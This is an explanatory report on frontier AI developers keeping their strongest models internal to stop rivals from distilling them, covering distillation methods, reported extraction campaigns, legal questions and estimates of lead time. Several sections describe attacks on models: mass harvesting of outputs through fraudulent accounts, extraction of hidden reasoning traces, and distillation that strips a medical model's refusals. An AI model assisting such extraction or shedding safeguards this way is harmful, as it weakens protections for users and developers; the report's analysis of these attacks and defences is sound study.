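# Keeping the strongest AI models internal to stop rivals from copying their capabilities

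## What distillation is, and what it means to keep a model internal

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It matters to competition because anyone who buys access to a model receives its outputs, and a rival can train on them. Rivals gain the most from distilling frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability any developer has reached. To prevent this, a developer can keep its strongest model for its own staff, offer it only to approved customers, or sell a weaker one instead.

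### How customers reach a model

A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, puts the file for a leading model at several terabytes. Whoever holds the file can run the model, alter it and build on it. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep it on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's program sends a text prompt, and the developer's servers run the model on it and send back an answer. The customer pays by the amount of text sent and received.

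The customer therefore gets only the text the model writes. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the teacher is a model like GPT-5 or Claude, outsiders can't access its parameters, its internal states, or the probabilities it computed in choosing each word.

### How a student learns from a teacher's text

Those probabilities were central to the original technique. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In classical distillation the student learns to reproduce that whole set of probabilities. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) gives the standard measure of the student's error for language models. For a single text it comes to

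$$\text{loss} = \sum_i \sum_v T_i(v)\,\log\frac{T_i(v)}{S_i(v)}$$

Here $T_i(v)$ is the probability that the teacher gives to token $v$ at position $i$, and $S_i(v)$ is the student's probability for the same token. The inner sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. Training lowers the average of this loss over many prompts and texts. At each position, the student learns the teacher's probabilities for all the possible tokens as well as which token the teacher rated most likely. But the calculation requires the teacher's full probabilities and a shared way of splitting text into tokens, and the strongest models on sale usually don't provide either.

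An outsider is left with text, and text turns out to be enough for a simpler recipe. The follower (the developer behind the frontier) collects prompts in the area it cares about, sends each to the teacher and records the answer. It then trains its own model to make those answers likely. Chen and colleagues write the last step as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^t)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\log q_\theta(y^t \mid x)\big]$$

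where $\mathcal{T}$ is the collection of prompts and recorded answers and $q_\theta(y^t \mid x)$ is the probability that the student would write the teacher's answer $y^t$ to prompt $x$. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.1, that token adds about 2.3 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds about 0.1. Training nudges the parameters, over many thousands of answers, in whatever direction brings the loss down.

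In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) carried out the whole distillation process. They sent 48,000 prompts from public medical question sets to Meditron-7B, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, and recorded the replies. They then trained LLaMA-3 8B, an open-weight model of similar size, on 25,000 of the prompt-reply pairs, using a single graphics processor and adjusting only a small set of added parameters. This cost about $12, and on harmless questions the trained model's medical answers came close to Meditron's. The $12 figure is a poor guide to the cost of copying a frontier model, because both models were tiny by comparison. But the experiment shows that distillation takes few resources for someone who already has a decent model to start from.

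The simple recipe has known weaknesses. The student trains only on good answers, so it never learns which of its own habits to drop. In use, it must also continue from its own text, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Chen and colleagues address this by recording the student's own answers before training and then teaching it to prefer the teacher's answers. With GPT-5-Chat as teacher and four small open-weight students, their method matched or beat the best existing ones in 15 of 16 comparisons, without extra queries to the teacher. As methods improve, a follower can therefore learn more from the same harvested text, which makes any defence that relies on rationing the text less effective.

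The meaning of "distillation" has broadened along with the practice. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that the word now also covers using a frontier model to grade a student model's attempts as the student learns by trial and error. Distillers also value reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model produces while working towards an answer. Developers often hide these traces and show customers a summary. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that a trace can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

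To test how much the trace adds, OpenAI trained copies of one student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. Some copies got the exact traces, and others got only what a customer sees. ANI's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the students with exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks after the first round of training. But OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after further training they stayed ahead only at the largest computing budget tested, and the other students did better at smaller budgets. This was OpenAI's internal study of its own product, so the results deserve some caution. Taken at face value, they mean that traces help a follower but aren't necessary.

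### What passes to the student and what does not

Distillation can pass on a teacher model's habits as well as its skills, which the medical example shows. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), which compares AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), looks for distillation in shared vocabulary, response templates and the way an agent's stated plan lines up with its actions. One would expect a student model trained on thousands of a teacher's transcripts to pick up such habits. But shared habits do not prove distillation, because two models can also get them from similar public training data.

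Distillation does not give a follower the teacher's weights, source code, training methods or original training data, although a large enough set of the teacher's answers may substitute for some of that data. Toner insists that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale, because it works only as part of a larger training process, some phases of which it lets the follower shorten or skip. The follower still needs its own pretrained model, its own chips and people who know how to use them.

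Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the original model's safeguards. This is a reasonable expectation, because a follower gathers useful answers and has no reason to gather refusals. Some safeguards are also separate filters on the developer's servers, so a student model could not learn them.

Jahan and Sun tested their models on 50 prompts designed to draw out dangerous medical content. The student gave unsafe answers to 86% of them, compared with 66% for the teacher and 46% for the student's base model before any distillation. The teacher had only weak safeguards to pass on, and training on harmless answers seems to have damaged refusals that the base model already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found the same loss of refusals across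 several model families, though only with everyday instruction-following data and a light form of training. So a distilled model loses protection by default, although a follower that wanted refusals could train them back in.

### Developers distil their own models

Anthropic says frontier laboratories routinely distill their own models. Google, as Toner notes, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. A model's owner can do this under better conditions than any outsider. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) explains that the owner knows the teacher's design and training data and can usually use its full probabilities, while an imitator works without them. Company announcements don't always reveal whether a model was distilled. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes two cheaper models in the same family as its flagship, GPT-6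 Astra, as trained "with similar methods", which leaves open whether they were distilled from Astra.

Developers object to distillation by competitors. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, they widely accept it for a company's own models and for outside products that don't compete with theirs. Adversarial distillation is distillation without authorisation, usually in breach of the terms of service. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million such exchanges to three Chinese laboratories. The distinction is less clear in practice. Sokhansanj notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some degree, and that AI companies generally do this to one another.

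### What a model does while it stays inside

A company that withholds a model usually still uses it internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Staff may use the system to write code, prepare training data or run experiments for its successor. Every major model goes through a period of internal deployment, which AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports lasts months, while the developer tests and refines it. Withholding begins when the model is ready to sell but the company keeps it internal.

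The internal version can also differ from the one customers would get. Stix and colleagues note that companies experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An internal model might also have permission to change the company's own code. They acknowledge that much of this is conjecture, because companies publish little about internal use.

### Degrees of withholding

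Between a locked laboratory and an open shop there are several intermediate arrangements, and recent practice offers an example of each.

1. Internal use only: the start-up Safe Superintelligence plans a single product, a safe superintelligence, so Stix and colleagues expect it to keep every earlier model to itself.
2. Named partners: Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to a group of invited companies, as the business analysis *Release tension* (2026) reported.
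3. Vetted customers: a week later, according to the same article, OpenAI announced a version of GPT-5.4 with enhanced hacking skills for users who had passed its checks.
4. General release with safeguards: OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of September 2026, set out stronger safeguards for the release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity.
5. General release of a smaller model: OpenAI advertises GPT-6.1 Sol as "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's token prices. (It sells Astra too, so the example shows the kind of product and not a withheld original.)
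6. Delayed release: GPT-4 spent six months inside OpenAI before the public could use it, by Stix and colleagues' account.

The first four are ordered from closed to open. The fifth changes what is sold, and the sixth can be combined with any of the others. OpenAI combined two of the six for GPT-5.6 in June 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reports that the company started with a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and planned a general release in the following weeks.

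How well a follower can copy the strongest model depends on how much of that model's text it can get, and how soon. By that measure, general release with safeguards is much closer to unrestricted release than it sounds. A filter that blocks requests for help with a cyberattack still lets ordinary coding questions through, and OpenAI warns that a student model trained on many harmless answers to such questions may pick up skills that also help an attacker.

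### Four reasons to withhold

The first reason to keep a model internal is to deny extraction, which means keeping its outputs away from people who would train on them. *Release tension* calls this the surest defence against distillation, because a rival cannot copy answers it never receives.

Preventing misuse means stopping customers from using a model's answers directly to do harm. OpenAI's "Critical" rating applies to a model that, given the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A criminal could use such a model's help without training another model.

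Computing power is also scarce. Every answer uses chips that could be doing something else, and the largest models use the most. Anthropic has had to limit how much customers can use Claude at busy times. OpenAI decided to close its video app Sora partly to free capacity for a new model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*.

A laboratory can gain a commercial advantage by keeping a model internal and using it as a tool that competitors lack. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a laboratory with a narrow lead may do best to build products with its strongest model while rivals use the previous generation. Stix and colleagues go further, suggesting that a model that can do the work of AI researchers might be worth more to its owner for speeding up research than for licence fees.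 This motive differs from preventing extraction, though both involve keeping competitors out. A rival that rented the model to debug its software, without ever training on the answers, could reduce the owner's commercial advantage without extracting the model's capabilities.

A single decision can serve all four purposes because restricting a model keeps everyone from using it, whatever they wanted it for. A company that restricts a model for fear of hackers also denies distillers the text they need, saves chip capacity and reserves a good tool for itself. Outsiders then have trouble telling which reason led to the decision. *Release tension* lists three ways laboratories gain from restriction alongside the stated worry about misuse, but the fact that they gain is not evidence that they restricted a model for that reason.

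A developer's reason for keeping a model internal affects who gets access and how long the restriction lasts. A developer worried about misuse would give access to a reputable competitor and might lift the restriction once defenders had patched their systems. If the reason is a shortage of chips, the restriction ends when new data centres open. A developer trying to prevent extraction would refuse even a reputable competitor and keep the restriction for as long as a follower could still learn from the model.

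If a model is too dangerous to sell or too expensive to run for the public, the developer would keep it internal anyway, so preventing copying requires no further sacrifice. The decision is harder when the developer could sell the model safely and at a profit, and withholds it only so that nobody can learn from it. The only benefit is then the copying prevented, and Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be even the main reason Chinese developers keep up. The developer has to weigh that benefit against lost sales, the loss of outside scrutiny, and the lost chance to find problems that only wide use would expose.

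## What rivals can take from a public model, and what lesser defences prevent

Keeping a model internal to prevent copying makes sense only if rivals can learn a lot from a public model and less drastic defences don't stop them. Most of the evidence on both points comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can see traffic on their own servers that outsiders can't, but which also compete with the companies they accuse of copying.

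### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had been used for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mainly sought Claude's abilities in coding, tool use and agentic reasoning (planning and carrying out a task over many steps). DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, for use in trial-and-error training.

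MiniMax's conduct is the best evidence of what a follower wants. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so it evidently expected the new model's answers to be more useful than the previous model's. Withholding the new model would have denied MiniMax those answers, but Anthropic did not report how much they improved MiniMax's own model.

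Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attributions, based on network addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases sightings by partner companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with that company's product plans. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check this evidence. It also asserted, without offering data, that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It used that claim to support chip export controls, which it already favoured.

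*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the public reaction was sceptical. Commentators pointed out that others had accused Anthropic of taking training data without permission. Those accusations weaken Anthropic's standing to complain, but they are irrelevant to whether the exchanges took place.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of harvesting Claude's outputs, and attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba. That is about nine times the February total, and it came after Anthropic had announced detection systems and stricter account checks. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on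 the replies. It counted more than 12 million distillation attempts by DeepSeek in 14 days of July, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

Nearly all the misuse cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the report behind these figures, involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one, a distillation case, involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos classes. Anthropic chose the cases for being notable, so they aren't a representative sample. Still, they suggest that rivals find plenty to copy in models below the top of the range, and that withholding only the very best model would not have prevented most of this copying.

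Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that Moonshot denied the central charge in July, saying its Kimi K3 model did not come from distillation, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Neither Lichtenberg's article nor the one in The Straits Times includes a reply from the accused companies. The US government has sided with the accusers. Exame reports that the FBI and two other agencies named six Chinese companies in an alert on 8 September. The alert strengthens the case only to the extent that the agencies had evidence of their own.

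### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI had made a similar complaint in February 2026. According to Just Security, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, on 30 September. The campaign it describes tried to obtain hidden reasoning traces, which OpenAI doesn't sell.

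CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw the first activity on 1 July and counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. The 16,000 prompts are a thousandth of the number Anthropic counted in February, but this comparison somewhat understates the threat, because each successful prompt would have produced a trace that ordinary customers don't receive.

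OpenAI described the attempts as "not necessarily successful" but gave no success rate. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI didn't name the models involved or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity without citing technical evidence. When CyberScoop asked for more detail, OpenAI declined "for security reasons".

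Independent researchers have confirmed part of this story. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* describes work by a group from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, the research organisation MATS and the security company Snyk. They showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning traces from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After the three companies changed their systems, the researchers could no longer repeat the attacks.

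The same group compared open-weight models with the hidden traces of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On some prompts, Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote strikingly similar text. A DeepSeek model and an American open-weight model, Inkling, showed no such likeness to the Claude traces. Common public training data is therefore a less likely explanation, since it would probably have affected all three models. But the researchers warned that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Moonshot might, for example, have trained on Claude's text that someone else had collected.

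Newer accusations have less evidence behind them. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, the news site The Information cited anonymous sources who said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Neither company had confirmed this, and nobody has published server logs or training data that would settle it.

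### How much a follower gains

The companies' disclosures count prompts and accounts. If accurate, they show that several competitors thought harvesting a model's answers was worth a large effort. One reason is that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains. A competitor that lags in coding, for example, can devote its whole effort to coding.

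The size of the benefit is much harder to establish. Sokhansanj asks whether distillation advances models close to the frontier or mostly helps smaller ones. He points out that DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax in Anthropic's February count, yet has some of the strongest models in China. If the volume of harvested text determined quality, DeepSeek's models should have been weaker than theirs. His argument was fair when he made it in July 2026. Anthropic's later figure of 12 million attempts in a fortnight weakens it for any model DeepSeek trained afterwards, but the strength of DeepSeek's earlier models still needs another explanation.

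OpenAI's controlled experiment on reasoning traces avoids guessing what a rival's model was trained on. The baseline student models learned from the teacher's final answers, summaries of its reasoning and its interactions with software tools. The other student models learned from the exact traces.

The students with traces generally led after supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage, but after reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) they led only at the largest computing budget. ANI specifies that this budget was for answering, not training. Perhaps students that have learned to reason at the teacher's full length do badly when they have to stop early.

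OpenAI concluded that protecting traces can limit the transfer of dangerous cyber skills. The results support this for a follower that only fine-tunes, or that can afford long, expensive answers. But a serious competitor does its own reinforcement learning, and might lose little by training on visible output alone. The experiment also covered only one field, and OpenAI designed it to measure what traces add to the text customers already receive. The case for withholding a model depends more on how much that text teaches compared with no access to the teacher, which could be tested by comparing the baseline students with students that had never seen the teacher's work.

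Distillation sometimes fails when the teacher model is far more capable than the student, so developers already close behind the leader probably have the most to gain from a public model.

### Protecting the hidden reasoning

Hiding the reasoning trace is the simplest defence, but events in the summer of 2026 showed that it can fail. OpenAI has since trained its models to recognise and refuse requests for their hidden reasoning. It has also added classifiers, smaller programs that sort text into categories, to check inputs for extraction attempts and outputs for leaked reasoning, and it has tightened the API's rules on where stored reasoning can be reused.

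On 20 November 2026 OpenAI published a test of these protections. Automated attackers built on six different models targeted GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones, adapting their attempts to the system's responses. Their success rate at recovering reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0% with the original safeguards to 0.2% with the new ones. ANI reports that the rate for reasoning from the request in progress fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

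If the 16,000 prompts from late July had succeeded at the test's rates for earlier requests, the senders would have collected about 8,600 traces at 54% and about 32 at 0.2%. To make up the difference, they would have to send 270 times as many prompts, which would be much easier to notice.

This test was internal and covered the attacks that OpenAI's automated attackers could find. The July campaign used a method that OpenAI called novel, so a low score against known kinds of attack gives limited assurance against new ones. The test also measured only the extraction of traces. A follower that recovers no traces still keeps the ordinary answers it has paid for, and the baseline students in OpenAI's experiment learned from such answers.

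### Finding and banning distillers

To protect the ordinary answers, a developer has to recognise who is collecting them. A single prompt isn't enough to identify a distiller. Anthropic gives the example of a request for expert data analysis, which any business might send. The signs are huge volume, repetitive wording and a narrow focus on skills valuable for training, across many accounts. Anthropic therefore runs classifiers over its traffic as a whole, along with tools that look for accounts acting together. This works less well when a rival passes on its own customers' conversations, as Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did, because those questions are as varied as any other customers'.

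Account checks are meant to stop distillers before they start. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it has tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, which distillers had exploited most. But resellers offer access through large pools of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

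Both companies ban accounts in large numbers. OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, and that the pace rose over the summer. Anthropic says it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign's start, according to IBTimes UK. But a ban doesn't remove text the distiller has already saved, and at the peak of the Alibaba campaign, when there were nearly three million exchanges a day, two hours would be enough for about 250,000 exchanges. That is more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in its whole February account.

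The companies also share technical details that identify a campaign, so that a distiller caught by one developer has more trouble distilling another's models. How far they can cooperate depends partly on competition law and government policy.

Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its newer safeguards had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. This is the most favourable figure for lesser defences, but Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, so a distiller that learned to avoid detection would look like one that had stopped. A large percentage cut can also leave a useful amount of data. After such a cut, a campaign as big as Alibaba's would still yield between 1.5 million and 15 million exchanges. Jahan and Sun needed 25,000 prompt-reply pairs for their small medical model, though a frontier competitor would want far more.

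The sources behind the Astra allegations told The Information that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the Chinese laboratories towards distilling from OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. If that is right, the restrictions protected Claude but did little to slow Anthropic's competitors.

### Making the answers less useful for training

A developer that expects rivals to collect its model's answers could also try to make them less useful as training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) tests this idea on two sets of mathematics problems. A language model usually has many acceptable ways to continue a text, and the method changes how the developer's model, the teacher, chooses among them. It favours continuations that would harm a student model trained on them, while the teacher still reaches correct answers. In an example from a talk of the same name, the teacher solved 80%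 of the problems. Students trained on its altered text reached about 45% accuracy, compared with 62% for students trained on ordinary text.

That is a real loss to the follower, but a student at 45% has still learned something. The altered text also contains oddities, such as fragments of computer jargon in solutions to school maths problems about money. Paying customers would see these too, which is a drawback in a product sold for its clear explanations. The speaker expected that a determined follower could get around the method.

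*The Distillation Game* examines what happens when the student adapts. It treats the problem as a contest in which the teacher must stay useful to customers and the student makes the best use of whatever it gets. In symbols, the teacher looks for a way of answering $\pi$ that solves

$$\min_{\pi:\;U(\pi)\,\ge\,u}\;\;\max_{s}\;P(s,\pi)$$

where $U(\pi)$ is the usefulness of the answers to customers, $u$ is the lowest usefulness the developer will accept, and $P(s,\pi)$ is how well a student performs if it learns from those answers by strategy $s$. The inner maximum matters because a defence is only as good as its result against the student's best strategy. A passive student trains on every answer equally. An adaptive one gives more weight to the most valuable examples, and against such students the defences look considerably weaker. The constraint on usefulness explains why the problem persists: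 the clear, correct answers that customers pay for are also good training data.

RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to deter distillers, even if they make distillation much more expensive or the resulting models worse. Rivals will still have an incentive to distil as long as it beats the alternatives, so broader policy tools might be necessary. A developer might settle for less than deterrence, though. If a defence halves what a rival learns from each month of access, the developer benefits even if the rival keeps trying.

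### What the law protects

Sokhansanj, in an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, argues that US law mostly doesn't support the common claim by developers and politicians that distillation is theft. A distiller trains a model on another model's answers, which the usual forms of intellectual property don't cover well. Copyright can protect a developer's code, which distillation doesn't copy, but it doesn't cover text that a machine wrote without enough human authorship. Distillation by itself doesn't use a patented method, and the frontier laboratories haven't claimed that it does.

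Trade secret law is a closer fit, but it protects only information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. A developer can hardly call its ordinary answers secret when anyone with an account can get them. The best counterargument is that mass collection reveals far more about a model than a normal customer could learn. An American appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Compulife Software v. Newman* when it allowed a claim over the bulk copying of insurance quotes that were individually public. Sokhansanj replies that those quotes came from a company's private database and that the case also involved alleged copying of code.

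He made one exception, writing in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning, but that there was "no evidence that's happening". Since then, independent researchers have shown that it was possible, OpenAI has reported attempts, and Anthropic has accused Moonshot of recovering full traces from Claude. A developer has a much stronger claim to secrecy for reasoning traces it encrypts than for answers it sells to the public. His argument therefore still applies to ordinary answers, but it no longer rules out claims over stolen traces.

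For ordinary distillation, Sokhansanj recommends targeting the fraudulent access. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally doesn't treat a breach of the terms of service as a crime. Under the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, the test is whether a person entered a part of a system that was closed to them, not what their purpose was. Someone who uses false accounts to return after a developer has cut off access may well meet that test. Sokhansanj opposes new property rights in model outputs because they would also restrict legitimate open models and help a few large companies keep out competitors.

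This remedy gives a developer its strongest legal position against people who lie to get access or come back after a ban. It offers much less against a customer who gives their real name, pays the bill and then trains a competing model on the answers. The developer can sue that customer for breach of contract if it discovers the training, and it can refuse to sell to them.

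## How much time withholding can buy

If a developer keeps a model internal, a follower can still build an equal one on its own. Withholding therefore delays the follower, and the length of the delay depends on how fast the follower could have matched the model without copying it.

### Counting the added months

The calculation needs four quantities, all in months:

- $R$ is the time between the leader's finishing a model and its normal release.
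- $F$ is the time a follower needs after the release to match the model, with its outputs to train on.
- $I$ is the time the follower would need without those outputs, counted from the day the leader finishes.
- $W$ is the delay the leader adds to the normal release.

The follower takes whichever route is quicker. After a normal release the lead is the smaller of $R+F$ and $I$, and after a delayed release it is the smaller of $R+W+F$ and $I$. The benefit of withholding is the difference:

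$$\text{gain} = \min(R+W+F,\;I)\;-\;\min(R+F,\;I)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $R=2$, $F=4$ and $W=3$. With a normal release, a follower that trains on the model's outputs matches it 6 months after the leader finished it. With the delay, this takes 9 months. If the follower could match the model independently in 7 months ($I=7$), the three-month delay extends the lead by only one month. If it would need 12 months ($I=12$), the delay extends the lead by all three. If the leader never releases the model, only the independent route remains, so the lead grows from 6 months to 12 when $I=12$, but only to 7 when $I=7$.

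The time gained can't exceed the delay, $W$, or the time the outputs save the follower, $I-(R+F)$. The leader chooses $W$, knows $R$ and can estimate $F$ from earlier releases, so the main unknown is $I$. It is hard to observe because followers have always had frontier outputs to train on.

The formula somewhat overstates the benefit of withholding, because it treats $F$ as fixed. A follower keeps improving its own model during the delay, so it would probably need less than four months after a late release. The benefit also doesn't accumulate over repeated delays. A leader that withholds every model for three months extends its lead by up to three months in total, not by another three with each model.

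### The gaps between public models

The closest proxy for $F$ is the time between a leading model's release and that of a follower's model that performs as well. Several organisations have estimated this gap in 2026, using different tests.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single index. It also has a separate cybersecurity index, which it used in *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in several fields, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used data on the length of tasks that models can complete, according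 to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes research and interviews on AI, gives a figure for Chinese models across dozens of tests.

| Source | Date (2026) | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 4 on average |
| CAISI, in The Decoder | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five fields | about 8 |
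| AISI | July | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September | Open-weight and closed models, task length | about 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | October | Open-weight and closed models, cyber index | 6 to 7 |
| 80,000 Hours | late in the year | Chinese and US models, dozens of tests | about 6.5 |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has few such simulated networks. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI later reported a larger gap in cyber skills, but it used different tests,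 so the gap hasn't necessarily widened again.

The measured gap depends heavily on the test questions. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions the testers keep secret, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He suspects that Chinese developers optimize for the public benchmarks, perhaps unintentionally. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind, Asia Times reported, while CAISI estimated eight. However, *How far behind are open models* warns that private tests may make open-weight models look worse than they are, because testers often run them through outside hosting companies, which may host them poorly.

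### Why public gaps understate the lead

All these figures count from a release, so they leave out $R$, the months a model first spends inside the company. This error grows when the leader withholds a stronger model. But a follower also takes time to release a finished model, which makes the public gap somewhat too long.

Suppose a leader releases one model in January, then finishes a better one in April but keeps it internal. In May a follower releases a model equal to the January one. Anyone comparing public models would conclude that the follower had caught up, but the follower would still have to match the April model, which may take many more months. Something like this happened in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on sale. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on the public comparison, but also noted that OpenAI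 and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

Even with complete public data, a developer that withholds a model needs a slightly different measure from the one researchers usually take. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach what the leader has now. Researchers usually measure the first, but the lead formula uses the second, which is a forecast. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one widely used index, matching the score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, according to a calculation in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). Claude Fable 5 already stood at 60, and the 3.4 months are no guide to how long the remaining nine points would take.

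### How long a follower would need alone

Estimates of $I$ start from the follower's disadvantage in computing power. 80,000 Hours reports that, based on computing power alone, researchers would expect Chinese models to be about 13 months behind, twice the gap they observe. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that distillation closes roughly half of the gap. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

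These numbers give an upper limit on the time a leader can gain by withholding its models. Both 80,000 Hours figures compare public models, so $R$ cancels out, and a leader that never released anything would gain at most $13-6.5=6.5$ months. Khan's estimate implies a limit of a little under three to six months. The limit for one company is lower still, because the estimates compare distillation from every American model with distillation from none. A follower without access to one model can still learn from the leader's older models, a smaller model trained on the withheld one, or a competitor's nearly equal product.

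Estimating distillation's effect by subtraction is also risky, because the remainder includes everything else that helps Chinese companies. The 13-month figure depends on how computing power converts into time, and national totals can be a misleading basis for that conversion. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China will stay only three to six months behind even if America has five times the computing power, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses.

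Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that distillation can make a follower's computing power go several times further, which isn't quite enough to make up for a tenfold shortage. The conclusion draws on cases such as DeepSeek's training of small open-weight models on the outputs of its own R1. On mathematics questions, these small models matched models that had needed many times more computing power, but the saving was much smaller on graduate-level science questions. The open-weight model Olmo 3, whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Collecting enough text to distil a model is not an obstacle, since about 4 billion tokens were enough for R1 and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

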